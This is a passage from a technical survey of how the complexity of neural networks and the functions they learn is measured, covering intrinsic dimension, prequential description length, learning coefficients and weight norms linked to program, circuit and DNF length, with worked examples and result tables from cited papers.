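| MNIST, pixels shuffled | Fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| MNIST, pixels shuffled | Convolutional | 44,426 | 1,400 |
| MNIST, labels shuffled | Fully connected | 959,610 | 190,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fully connected | 656,810 | 9,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 62,006 | 2,900 |
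| Balancing a pole | Fully connected | 562 | 4 |
| Playing Pong from pixels | Convolutional | 1,005,974 | 6,000 |

The value for shuffled labels uses training accuracy, since no network can predict random labels on new images. It is about 250 times the value for real labels, so the measure separates memorising from learning a rule. Intrinsic dimension also changes little with network size. Across 20 fully connected networks on MNIST, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24, while the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33. Because z and two random seeds are enough to reconstruct the network, the measure also gives an upper bound on the description length of its weights.

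Intrinsic dimension is limited as a measure of a target function's complexity because it also depends on how well the architecture suits the task. In the shuffled-pixel experiment, applying one fixed shuffle to every image only reordered the inputs. The fully connected network's intrinsic dimension did not change, but the convolutional network's rose almost fivefold because convolutions rely on neighbouring pixels being related.

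Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, turn the idea into a theorem. They define the intrinsic dimension as the smallest d for which a random d-dimensional plane is certain to contain a solution. Suppose a network with one hidden layer of M ReLU units has to reproduce exactly a similar network with R units, on inputs with D coordinates. For D of at least 5, the intrinsic dimension satisfies

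$$R(D-2) + M \;\le\; d_{\mathrm{int}} \;\le\; R(D+1) + M.$$

The upper bound comes from counting conditions. Copying each of the R units fixes D + 2 numbers, and silencing each of the other M − R units fixes one, its output weight, at zero. With D = 100, R = 5 and M = 1,000, the intrinsic dimension is between 1,490 and 1,505, although the network has 102,000 weights and biases. Doubling M raises the intrinsic dimension by 1,000, even though the target is the same. The insensitivity to size that Li and colleagues observed therefore does not hold in general, and may be partly due to their 90% threshold, which accepts approximate solutions. They chose that threshold because the dimension needed to match full performance varied widely and was sometimes close to the total number of parameters.

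The formula also counts a target unit the same whether it barely bends the function or bends it sharply. Region counts share this problem.

In *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks*, ten dimensions were enough to match the loss of full training on an example physics problem, although training took longer. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) applied the method to pretrained language models. Training only 200 parameters brought RoBERTa to 90% of its full performance on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. They also found that pretraining lowers the intrinsic dimension of later tasks, and that larger models tend to have lower values after the same number of pretraining steps.

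These 200 numbers measure how much the model has to change to perform the new task. They do not describe the final function, because the starting point θ₀ now contains everything the model learned in pretraining. The 90% threshold is also lenient for MRPC, where about two thirds of the sentence pairs match, so a model that always answers "yes" is right about two thirds of the time.

### The local dimension of representations

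The second kind of intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe a set of representations locally. A common way to estimate it uses only each point's two nearest neighbours. Let r₁ and r₂ be the distances from a point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the points are spread evenly over that small neighbourhood and vary in d directions, the volume within a distance r is proportional to r^d. The nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂, so

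$$\Pr\!\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1} > m\right) = m^{-d} \quad \text{for } m \ge 1.$$

The average of ln(r₂/r₁) is therefore 1/d, so the reciprocal of its average over all the points estimates d. For example, an average of 0.1 gives a dimension of 10.

The neighbour estimate can be very different from the effective rank. For example, points along the closed curve (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, ..., cos 50t, sin 50t) have 100 uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance, so their effective rank is 100. But a single number, t, specifies each point, and with enough points the neighbour estimate is 1. The two differ because effective rank measures how many dimensions a flat space would need to contain the data, while local dimension allows the data to lie on a curved surface.

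*Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (Ansuini, Laio and colleagues, 2019) applied the neighbour estimate to each layer of trained image classifiers. In every layer, the dimension was far below the number of units. It rose over the early layers and then fell towards the output, and networks with a lower dimension in the last hidden layer were more accurate on new images. This pattern did not appear in untrained networks, in networks trained on random labels, or when the dimension was estimated with linear methods.

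The dimension of representations also peaks in language models, but the high-dimensional layers seem to be useful. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2025) found a stretch of layers with high local dimension in five pretrained models. Representations from these layers were the first to work well on other language tasks, and models that reached the peak in earlier layers predicted text better. Low dimension is therefore not a sign of quality in every layer.

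### From a simple representation to a simple function

A network can compute a complicated function from a very simple representation. The parity of n bits depends only on how many of them are 1, so a network can compute it with hidden units that all receive the same sum, x₁ + … + xₙ, and differ only in their thresholds. Its first-layer matrix then has rank 1, like that of the exclusive-or network in the first section, yet parity has the highest possible average sensitivity and Fourier degree. Similarly, the sawtooth network passes a single number from each copy of the tooth to the next, but its output has 1,024 teeth.

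*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) builds datasets from features that each occupy one dimension, and ranks the features by how many linear pieces a classifier needs to use them. Some need a single threshold, while others divide the line into five or seven slabs that alternate between the classes. Networks trained on a mixture of these features relied entirely on the simplest one. Scrambling it reduced their accuracy to chance, and scrambling all the others had no effect. Because every feature has dimension 1, counting dimensions cannot describe the networks' preference for the simplest.

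The effective rank can also change when the function does not. Suppose two hidden ReLU units have uncorrelated values of equal size, so that the singular values of their representation are equal and its effective rank is 2. Rescaling the first unit by a factor of 100, as described in the first section, leaves the output unchanged, but the singular values are now in the ratio 100 to 1 and the effective rank is about 1.06. If the next operation is linear, the following weights can undo any invertible change of basis, so the representation can vary even more without changing the function.

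Exact rank does not change under an invertible change of basis, but in practice it is almost always at its maximum. The true local dimension does not change either, although an estimate from a limited number of points can. Effective rank is useful for comparing networks if training reliably settles on similar scales for the units, which the definition does not guarantee.

### Higher rank and better retention

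*The Grokked Illusion* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) also challenges the usual view that lower rank is better. It compares two small transformers that add whole numbers modulo 67. One was trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. The other came from the kind of random walk through weight space that Pakman and colleagues used, which favours solutions that occupy a large volume. Both had the same weight norm and were right on every test example.

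The researchers then made each network memorise 500 new examples while continuing to train on the old ones. With random new examples, accuracy on the original test set fell to about 75% for the AdamW network and about 95% for the other. The gap narrowed as the new task became more like the old one. When the new task was also addition, but with division by 37, accuracy was about 97% for the AdamW network and 100% for the other.

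Before the new examples, the two networks had very different effective ranks in most layers, out of a maximum of 128:

| Weight matrix | AdamW | Random walk |
|---|---|---|
| Attention queries | 2.2 | 96.8 |
| Attention keys | 7.2 | 97.4 |
| Attention values | 33.6 | 84.2 |
| Attention output | 36.2 | 83.5 |
| First feed-forward layer | 48.1 | 116.1 |
| Second feed-forward layer | 33.7 | 116.6 |

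Zhang, Chan and colleagues suggest that the high-rank network has richer features, which act as a buffer when it has to store new information. The ranks may instead be high because much of the random-walk network is noise that the task never shaped. A 128 × 128 matrix of independent normal random numbers has an effective rank of about 103, close to the values for the queries and keys. This noise could still be unused capacity that helps with storing new examples, but it would not be a richer representation of the old task.

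The comparison also used only one starting network of each kind, with ten repetitions of the memorising stage, and the two networks differed in training loss as well as rank. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and propose changing the effective rank directly during training to test whether it matters. They also cite earlier work in which encouraging low-rank weights made networks harder to fool with small changes to their inputs. Low rank may therefore help a network withstand changes to its inputs but hurt it when its weights have to change.

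## Description length measured by predicting labels in sequence

Intrinsic dimension limits how many numbers one needs to store to rebuild a trained network. The minimum description length (MDL) principle measures complexity in bits instead. Under this principle, the best model of a dataset gives the shortest combined description of the model and the data, so a complicated model is worth using only if it saves more bits in describing the data than are needed to describe the model.

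In the usual setting, Alice and Bob both have the inputs, such as a set of images, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they have agreed on a model p, she can send the label y of an input x in −log₂ p(y|x) bits. A label with a predicted probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 0.99 takes about 0.014 bits. The total number of bits is the standard classification loss, so lowering the loss shortens the message.

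Without a model, encoding each label takes log₂ K bits, where K is the number of classes. This uniform code uses 199 kbits (thousand bits) for the 60,000 training labels of MNIST and 166 kbits for the 50,000 of CIFAR-10. A trained network predicts labels much better, but Bob doesn't have it and can't train it without the labels.

### Two-part and variational codes

In a two-part code, Alice first sends the network's weights θ and then the labels:

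$$L_{\text{two-part}} = L(\theta) - \sum_i \log_2 p_\theta(y_i|x_i).$$

L(θ) is the number of bits the chosen code uses for the weights. At the standard 32 bits per weight, a network with a million weights takes 32 million bits, nearly 200 times as many as the uniform code uses for the CIFAR-10 training labels.

Most weights don't need 32 bits, because small changes to them barely affect the loss. A variational code takes advantage of this. Alice and Bob agree on a prior distribution α over weights, and Alice chooses a second distribution β that covers the weights she would be happy to use. The code length is

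$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\Vert\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta}\Big[-\sum_i \log_2 p_\theta(y_i|x_i)\Big],$$

where KL(β‖α), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log₂(β(θ)/α(θ)) under β.

The "bits-back" argument explains the first term. Suppose a weight has 1,024 equally likely values under the prior, and any of 64 of them would work. Naming one value takes 10 bits. But Alice can use 6 bits of another message to choose among the 64, and Bob can recover those 6 bits once he knows β. The net length is 4 bits, or log₂(1,024/64).

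### A prequential code with four blocks

A prequential code avoids sending weights altogether. Alice and Bob agree on an architecture, a training procedure and a random seed. Alice sends the first block of labels with the uniform code. Both then train the same network on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to send the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. If B_s is block s, n₁ is the size of the first block and θ_s are the weights after training on the first s blocks, the length is

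$$L_{\text{preq}} = n_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{s=1}^{S-1}\ \sum_{i \in B_{s+1}} \log_2 p_{\theta_s}(y_i|x_i).$$

Suppose there are 64 labels and two classes, and the final network, trained on all 64, has an average training loss of 1/32 bit per label.

| Block | Labels | Labels already sent | Loss per label (bits) | Cost (bits) | Cost under final network | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 0.25 | 7.75 |
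| 2 | 8 | 8 | 0.75 | 6 | 0.25 | 5.75 |
| 3 | 16 | 16 | 0.5 | 8 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 32 | 32 | 0.25 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Total | 64 | | | 30 | 2 | 28 |

The message takes 30 bits, compared with 64 for the uniform code. If Bob had started with the final network, it would have taken only 2. The extra 28 bits are the prequential regret, which researchers interpret as the number of bits needed to describe the model. Regret is low when the learner needs few examples, so a function is "simple" in this sense if it can be learned quickly.

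### Compressing the labels of MNIST and CIFAR-10

*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) compared these codes on image labels. The two-part figures are lower bounds because they include only the weights.

| Code | MNIST (kbits) | MNIST test accuracy | CIFAR-10 (kbits) | CIFAR-10 test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| Two-part, 32 bits per weight | > 8,600 | 98.4% | > 428,000 | 92.9% |
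| Two-part, compressed network | > 400 | 98.4% | > 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Two-part, random subspace | > 9.28 | 90% | > 92.8 | 70% |
| Variational | 24.1 | 95.5% | 89.0 | 61.6% |
| Prequential | 4.10 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |

The random-subspace row multiplies the intrinsic dimensions that Li and colleagues measured by 32 bits per coordinate. For MNIST, this gives 290 × 32 = 9,280 bits.

The prequential code compressed the MNIST labels to 2.1% of their length under a uniform code, and the CIFAR-10 labels to 27%. An accurate network with far more weights than training examples can therefore compress the training labels, even though the message includes everything the receiver needs to rebuild the network. Two-part codes had suggested otherwise because they use bits to specify weights whose exact values don't matter.

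The compression also depends on real structure in the data. The counting argument from the first section shows that almost no set of random labels has a code much shorter than the uniform one. Ordinary training can fit random labels, but when Blier and Ollivier trained a network to minimise the variational code length on them, it predicted a uniform distribution over the labels and its weights contained no information.

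The poor variational results were surprising because variational training directly minimises its own code length. Blier and Ollivier suggest three possible causes. The optimisation may have been imperfect. The distribution β treated every weight as an independent Gaussian, which may poorly match the true distribution of good weights. Or the ideal Bayesian code, which the variational code approximates from above, may itself be longer than the prequential one. They think the prior is unlikely to be the cause, since changing it made little difference.

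The prequential totals leave out the length of the training program, which Alice and Bob share in advance. A one-kilobyte program would add about 8 kbits, roughly twice the MNIST total of 4.10 kbits. The MNIST total therefore measures how much the labels add for someone who already has a good learning procedure, and it is not an upper bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of the labels given the images.

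### Block size, optimiser and data order

Code length depends on how Alice and Bob train. In the four-block example, suppose they skip the last retraining and send the final 48 labels using the network trained on the first 16. Those 48 labels then take 0.5 bits each, so the total rises from 30 bits to 38 and the regret from 28 to 36, even though the data and the final network are the same.

Large networks also tend to overfit the first few blocks. On CIFAR-10, Blier and Ollivier's best network beat the uniform code on new labels after about 1,000 examples, but its total code length didn't fall below the uniform code's until about 5,000. Letting Alice choose the best of several models for each block cut the total from 45.3 to 34.6 kbits. Letting her choose only how long to train a single network cut it to 34.9 kbits.

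*Sequential Learning of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL* (Bornschein, Li and Hutter, 2022) tests other training procedures. The best general method updates one network continuously, mixing new examples with replayed old ones. Its description lengths, converted to bits, are about 3.0 kbits for MNIST and 31.9 kbits for CIFAR-10. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, three changes to the training recipe and network reduced the length from 46.7 to 33.6 kbits. Standardising the convolutional weights had the largest effect.

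One drawback of continuous updating is the warm-start problem, in which a network that starts from weights fitted to earlier data often generalizes less well than one trained from scratch on the same examples. With enough computing power, retraining from scratch gave a shorter code than continuous updating on CIFAR-100.

The description length also depends on the order of the data. Random shuffling adds noise without changing the expected length, but if the dataset were sorted with all the cats before all the dogs, the labels of the first dogs would take many bits to encode. Comparisons between networks therefore need to use the same order or average over several orders.

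Because of this dependence, prequential length is a property of a learning procedure and a dataset, so a fixed function with no training history doesn't have one. But because it reflects the whole learning curve, it can detect differences that final accuracy misses. Bornschein and colleagues put three digits in each image, one per colour channel, and always used the red digit as the label. After 100,000 examples, networks that saw all three channels did about as well on held-out images as those that saw only red. The code was about 430 bits shorter for the red-only network, because the others had to learn to ignore the distracting digits.

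### Whether the code contains the model

At the end of the prequential code, Bob has both the labels and the trained network, so Blier and Ollivier interpret the regret as the amount of information that the trained weights contain about the data. But the bits Alice sends encode only the labels, not the weights. The claim that the message "contains" the model therefore needs a definition of the model's own length.

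*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a code for a network's final weights. Let X be the training inputs, Y the labels and θ the final weights. If we keep X fixed, repeatedly draw the labels from their true distribution P(Y|X), and train on each draw, we get a distribution T(θ|X) over final weights. A code based on this distribution can give short codewords to the weights that training often produces.

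The theorem needs one main assumption,

$$Q_\theta(Y|X) \ge T(Y|X,\theta).$$

The left side is the probability that the trained network gives to the actual training labels. The right side is the probability that someone who knew only the inputs and the final weights would assign to those labels. Under this assumption, the regret R satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \ \ge\ I(Y;\theta\,|\,X) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P \,\Vert\, Q_{\text{preq}})\big],$$

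where Q_preq is the probability that the prequential code gives to the full set of labels. I(Y;θ|X) is the mutual information between labels and weights, and serves as the description length of the weights. If training is deterministic, it equals the average length of θ in the code built from T(θ|X). If training is random, it subtracts the bits that Bob could get back, as in the variational code.

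To prove this, we split the regret, log₂(Q_θ/Q_preq), into log₂(Q_θ/P) + log₂(P/Q_preq). The first part is at least log₂(T(Y|X,θ)/P(Y|X)) by the assumption. This bound equals log₂(T(θ|X,Y)/T(θ|X)) by Bayes' rule, and its average is the mutual information. The average of the second part is the KL term.

The assumption is plausible when a network fits its labels well and many sets of labels would lead to the same weights. It fails for networks that underfit, and can fail for those that memorise so thoroughly that every label can be recovered from their weights. Nobody can check it directly for a real network, because T has no known formula.

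The theorem is also weak when the inputs nearly determine the labels, because mutual information cannot exceed the uncertainty in the labels given the inputs. If every image has only one possible label, redrawing the labels changes nothing and this description length is zero, however complicated the learned function is. The assumption then holds only if the training loss is exactly zero. Since most photographs in CIFAR-10 have an obvious label, the theorem gives little reason to interpret regret on that dataset as the length of a program for the network.

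Yang and colleagues also tested whether regret correlates with the generalization gap. They trained 540 ResNets on CIFAR-10, varying depth, batch size, dropout rate and weight decay, and computed the regret over 40 blocks of increasing size. Its correlation with the gap was 0.92 for both loss and error rate. The best competing measure reached 0.84 for loss and 0.72 for error, and a direct estimate of the information in the weights reached 0.25 and 0.08. Correlations were similarly strong for 99 networks on CIFAR-100. Three of those networks, which had each fitted under a quarter of their training labels, had negative regret, which cannot bound any description length.

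The high correlation between regret and the generalization gap follows partly from how regret is defined. Each block after the first is predicted by a network that hasn't trained on it, so the prequential total is a sum of losses on unseen examples. Regret subtracts the final training loss from this total, which gives something close to a generalization gap averaged over different amounts of training data. Regret is still useful because computing it doesn't require a separate test set, but its correlation with the gap is weak evidence that simpler networks generalize better.

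Their theoretical guarantee on test error doesn't solve this problem. The bound includes a term for specifying which m of the m + n examples were used for training, out of C possible splits. If a deterministic network labeled exactly m of the examples correctly, a random split would put all m of them in the training set with probability 1/C. The bound rules out only events less likely than that, so it allows every test label to be wrong.

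### Excess over the test loss

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract the final network's test loss instead of its training loss:

$$\mathrm{EDL} = L_{\text{preq}} - n \cdot L_{\text{test}}.$$

If the network in the four-block example has a test loss of 1/8 bit per label, encoding 64 new labels with it would take 8 bits. Its excess description length (EDL) is then 30 − 8 = 22 bits, compared with a regret of 28.

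The choice matters when labels are random. A network that memorises n random labels has almost no training loss, so its regret is about n log₂ K bits, as high as for any comparable set of labels learned from scratch. But memorising them doesn't improve its predictions for new labels. If it gives all K classes equal probability on new inputs, its test loss is log₂ K and its EDL is about zero. Regret therefore includes what the network memorised, while EDL is meant to include only what carries over to new data.

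EDL is non-negative on average if no training step is expected to raise the loss on new data. Training for too long breaks this condition. A network that memorises random labels usually becomes overconfident, which raises its test loss above log₂ K and can make its EDL negative. A negative EDL is a useful sign of overfitting, but it is not a code length.

Donoway and colleagues developed the measure to help distinguish fine-tuning that brings out an ability a language model already has from fine-tuning that teaches a new one. Pretraining can reduce the number of bits needed to learn a task, so the number measures the change from the starting network to the final one.

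*Requential Coding* (2026) tries to keep unpredictable data from adding to the code length. A generative model trains on samples it produces, and a stronger teacher model selects which ones to use. The code records only the teacher's selections, so its length doesn't depend on the number of weights or the randomness of a dataset.

### From colour to digits to watermarks

A two-part code makes a specific prediction about training. If a model costs L bits to describe and leaves a loss of ℓ bits per label, its total for N labels is L + Nℓ. A simple model has a low L and usually a high ℓ, so it gives the shortest code when data are scarce. A more complex and accurate model takes over at

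$$N = \frac{L_{\text{complex}} - L_{\text{simple}}}{\ell_{\text{simple}} - \ell_{\text{complex}}}.$$

If the complex model costs 700 bits more but saves 0.7 bits per label, the switch comes at 1,000 labels.

Marty and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested this prediction with coloured handwritten digits. The network had to decide whether a digit was at least 5. In one scenario, the colour matched the label 75% of the time and the digit's shape always did. Networks relied on colour when they had few training examples and on shape when they had more.

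In another scenario, 15% of the labels disagreed with the digit. Colour alone was useless because its relationship to the label was reversed between two groups of images. A column of black and white pixels, the watermark, identified an image's group, so colour and watermark together determined the label. To use them, a network had to memorise 50 watermark patterns for each group. Networks relied on the digit at intermediate amounts of data, then switched to the watermark when given more. The switch made them more accurate on familiar images but less robust, because the watermark would fail on images with new patterns.

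To predict the switching points, Marty and colleagues trained separate networks on data in which only one feature was informative. They calculated L by subtracting each network's final loss on held-out data from its loss throughout training and summing the differences. Across many settings of noise and watermark complexity, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. The networks switched gradually, though the theory predicts a sudden switch.

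This is good evidence that learning curves for separate features predict which feature a network will use when those features compete, but weaker evidence that networks minimise description length. Because L measures how much data a network needs to learn a feature, the results also fit a simpler explanation, that networks use a more accurate feature once they have enough data to learn it. The experiments used only small fully connected networks, so it is unclear how well the prediction works for larger ones.

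### Description-length objectives for transformers

If short descriptions are desirable, one could train networks directly to have them. But description length under a two-part code depends on how the weights are encoded, and an arbitrary encoding can give a simple function a long description. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformers have description-length objectives that largely avoid this problem. As the limits on the network's time and memory grow, the lowest achievable total description length comes within a constant of the best that any two-part code can achieve, whatever the dataset.

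The proof builds a transformer whose fixed weights simulate a general-purpose computer. The program is stored in a series of learnable vectors placed before the input. More layers give the program more steps, and more vectors give it more memory. The code for weights uses |z| bits to encode a program z of length |z|, so any function with a short program has a set of weights with a short code.

This guarantee doesn't provide a way to find those weights, and the constant may be large compared with a real dataset. Shaw and colleagues so also built a version that works with gradient descent. It is a variational code whose prior is a mixture of several Gaussians shared by groups of weights, which favors weights that cluster around a few values. They proved that it has the same kind of guarantee, then trained transformers to compute parity and tested them on longer strings.

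| Starting weights | Objective | Cost of weights (bits) | Training accuracy | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary loss | – | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Built by hand | Description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The objective strongly favours the hand-built solution, whose weights take about 3,000 times fewer bits to encode, but training from random weights never came close to it. In a smaller network with the same problem, the mixture had collapsed into a single broad peak, which removed the reward for clustering. So a good measure of simplicity is not enough to make training find simple functions.

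Program length also doesn't account for running time. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) adds a time limit to the two-part code and calls the length of the best model within that limit "epiplexity". The output of a secure pseudorandom generator has a short program, but no fast program can distinguish it from random bits. Its epiplexity is close to zero, and nearly all of its description length counts as randomness. For a learner with limited computing power, epiplexity may be a better measure of what there is to learn than Kolmogorov complexity.

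### Compressibility and the local learning coefficient

Another way to choose a code for weights is to give short codewords to functions that many weight settings compute. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) does this with singular learning theory, which studies models in which many weight settings are equivalent. This approach is similar to using the prior over functions P(f), but it counts all weight settings that give nearly the same predictions.

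Around a solution, let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings that raise the loss by at most ε. For small ε,

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\log \epsilon)^{m-1},$$

where λ is the local learning coefficient and m is a whole number that makes a smaller correction. With two weights and a loss of w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is w₁² and w₂ has no effect, the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = 1/2. A model with d weights that all matter independently has λ = d/2, and redundancy lowers it.

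Urdshals and colleagues prove that, if the model can represent the true data distribution, some two-part code for n examples is longer than the ideal code for that distribution by about λ log n, plus smaller terms. A lower λ means that a good enough solution takes fewer bits to specify. Unlike ordinary flatness, λ doesn't change when ReLU units are rescaled, because rescaling multiplies the volume by a constant without changing the exponent.

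One study compared estimates of λ with the compressibility of Pythia language models of up to 6.9 billion weights. Each weight was rounded to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values, and compressibility was measured by the smallest number of values that kept the increase in loss below 0.5. Over a large range of training checkpoints, this number rose linearly with the estimated λ (R² = 0.98). Models with a higher λ were harder to compress, as the theory predicts.

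The fit is weaker evidence than it appears from the R². Both quantities rose during training, so some of the agreement could come from a shared trend. The fits also leave out some checkpoints. The theory predicts a straight line for the number of bits per weight, which is the logarithm of the number of values, and not for the number of values itself, although the two are hard to tell apart over a narrow range. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that the true λ of a large transformer is unknown and that their estimates depend on the sampling method's settings.

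## Weight norm and formula length as substitutes for program length

A weight norm is much easier to compute than a description length, which takes repeated training or a carefully chosen code for the weights. The squared L2 norm, for example, is the sum of the squared weights. Training also tends to keep norms small, either directly through weight decay or as a side effect of choices such as stopping early. If a small norm implied a short program, this tendency could help explain why trained networks learn simple functions.

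One reason for doubt is that rescaling a network's units can change its norm without changing the function, as the first section showed. Several recent theorems avoid this problem by taking the smallest norm of any network that computes the function. This minimum depends only on the function and the architecture.

### Program length in looped transformers

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studies a transformer that applies the same block of layers over and over, and gains one blank position of working memory at each step. With no limit on the number of steps, it can run any program. Every weight must be a multiple of a fixed step δ, such as 0.01, and stay within fixed limits. For these networks,

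$$\min_{F_\theta = f} \frac{\lVert \theta \rVert_p^p}{\delta^p} \;\sim\; \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)}.$$

F_θ is the function the network computes with weights θ, and ‖θ‖_p^p is the sum of the weights' absolute values, each raised to the power p. Ordinary weight decay corresponds to p = 2. The minimum covers networks of every size, and ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows.

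The fixed precision is essential because it makes every nonzero weight at least δ in size, so each one adds at least 1 to the left side. The left side is therefore at least the number of nonzero weights, and it is close to that number in the networks that minimize it, where nearly all nonzero weights are exactly δ in size. The theorem is therefore mainly about how few connections a network needs.

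To get from small weights to a short program, let N be the value of the left side for some network. The network has at most N nonzero weights. After removing every unit with no nonzero incoming weights, at most about N units remain, so giving a nonzero weight's position within its row takes about log₂ N bits. The weights' values and the number of nonzero weights in each row add only a constant multiple of N bits. A fixed program can read this list and simulate the network, so K(f) is at most N log₂ N plus a constant multiple of N.

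Musat turns a short program into small weights by storing it in the positions of the nonzero entries of a mostly empty matrix. For example, a 4 × 4 matrix with two nonzero entries has 120 possible patterns, so it can store almost 7 bits. In a large matrix, the position of each nonzero entry can store many bits, so a program of n bits needs only about n/log₂ n nonzero entries. A small set of extra weights reads the matrix one entry at a time and copies the program into working memory. Another fixed set then runs it.

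The two sides may converge very slowly. For a program of a million bits, K/log₂ K is about 50,000, but Musat's formulas for the matrix give about 375,000 nonzero entries, not counting the weights that read it. A better choice of matrix size would narrow this gap. For functions with 128-bit truth tables, the theorem gives no useful ranking, because the fixed overhead of simulating a general-purpose computer could easily exceed the differences between the functions.

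Musat also finds that the equivalence does not easily extend to random weights. In larger and larger looped transformers with independently drawn weights, the chance of a small norm goes to zero if the expected number of nonzero weights grows without limit. If that number stays finite, almost all the networks never output anything. The theorem therefore doesn't support the claim that random weights mostly give simple functions. It doesn't contradict the results of Valle Pérez and colleagues either, since their networks had a fixed size and no loops.

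### Circuit size in residual networks

A Boolean circuit is a set of AND, OR and NOT gates in which each gate can use the inputs and the results of earlier gates. Its size is the number of gates. The exclusive-or of two bits has a circuit of size 4:

(x₁ OR x₂) AND NOT (x₁ AND x₂).

Circuit size can be much larger than program length because a program can repeat its instructions. A loop that runs a million times may take only a few lines of code, but a circuit for the same computation may need millions of gates.

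Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, relates circuit size to a norm for ReLU networks with residual connections. Since these networks compute real-valued functions, the circuits read and write numbers in binary and only have to match the function to within an error ε. A simplified version of Jacot's measure is

$$R(\theta) = \sum_i |\theta_i| \,\Big\lVert \frac{\partial f_\theta}{\partial \theta_i} \Big\rVert,$$

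which multiplies the size of each weight by how strongly the output depends on it. The rigorous version also limits how much later layers can amplify an error. This is not the norm that weight decay penalizes. Rescaling ReLU units changes the ordinary norm but not R, because multiplying a weight by 10 divides the corresponding derivative by 10.

To turn a network into a circuit, one can delete connections at random, keeping the important ones more often, and scale up those that remain so that the output stays about the same on average. Roughly (R/ε)² connections are enough to keep the error below ε, however large the original network was. To turn a circuit into a network, one can replace AND with the minimum of two numbers, OR with the maximum, and NOT with a change of sign. A few ReLU units can compute each of these. For example, max(x, y) = x + ReLU(y − x).

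The two directions do not match exactly, because converting a circuit to a network and back can square the number of gates, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. If 1,000 gates are enough for a function, minimising R guarantees only a circuit of about a million gates. R also depends on how steep the function is. A sudden jump from 0 to 1 needs few gates, but no network with a finite R can reproduce it exactly.

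Jacot also proves that, for functions whose circuits grow faster than 1/ε² as ε shrinks, a score based on circuit size is nearly convex: an average of simple functions is fairly simple. This is encouraging because convex problems are usually much easier to optimise, whereas no known algorithm for finding the smallest circuit does much better than brute force. But the convexity applies to functions, not to weights, and Jacot leaves it to future work to prove that gradient descent can exploit this.

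### DNF length in two-layer networks

A literal is an input bit or its negation. A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) joins literals with AND to make clauses, and joins the clauses with OR. The exclusive-or of two bits is

(x₁ AND NOT x₂) OR (NOT x₁ AND x₂),

which has a length of 4, the number of literals. A DNF cannot reuse intermediate results, so it can be much longer than a circuit. The parity of seven bits, for instance, needs 448 literals, but 24 gates are enough to compute it.

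Mingard, Seier and colleagues (2025), in *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data*, designed a two-layer network whose norm gives DNF length exactly. The fullest account is in a thesis from Oxford, Mingard (2025), *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*. First-layer weights can only be −1, 0 or 1, and each bias is 1 minus the number of +1 weights going into the unit. A hidden unit then outputs 1 if its clause is true and 0 otherwise. For the exclusive-or, the hidden units are

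- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

and the network outputs 1 if h₁ + h₂ is positive. Its four nonzero first-layer weights correspond to the four literals. Since each has a square of 1, the squared norm of the first layer equals the length of the formula, and the smallest squared norm that computes a function equals the length of its shortest DNF. The network can also negate the whole formula, so the shortest DNF may be one for the opposite function.

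This correspondence has no slack, but only because the design forces every hidden unit to be a clause.

### How the architecture changes the measure

| Source | Network | Norm | Matching complexity | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musat | Looped transformer, fixed precision | Sum of powers of the weights | Program length divided by its logarithm | Ratio approaches 1 for long programs |
| Jacot | Residual ReLU network of any size | Weights multiplied by their effect on the output | Circuit size, together with smoothness | Up to the square of the circuit size |
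| Mingard | Two layers, weights of −1, 0 or 1 | Number of nonzero first-layer weights | DNF length | None |

*Descriptive Complexity for Neural Networks via Boolean Networks* concerns network size instead of weight norm. It shows that for networks that use floating-point numbers and can run for any length of time, network size is polynomially related to the size of a matching set of Boolean rules.

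These measures can rank the same functions very differently. A short program can print a truth table that repeats the pattern 01001, because each output depends only on the input's position in the table modulo 5. But Mingard points out that the table's shortest DNF gets longer as the number of inputs grows. The invariance theorem does not limit this difference, because it applies only to differences between general-purpose programming languages.

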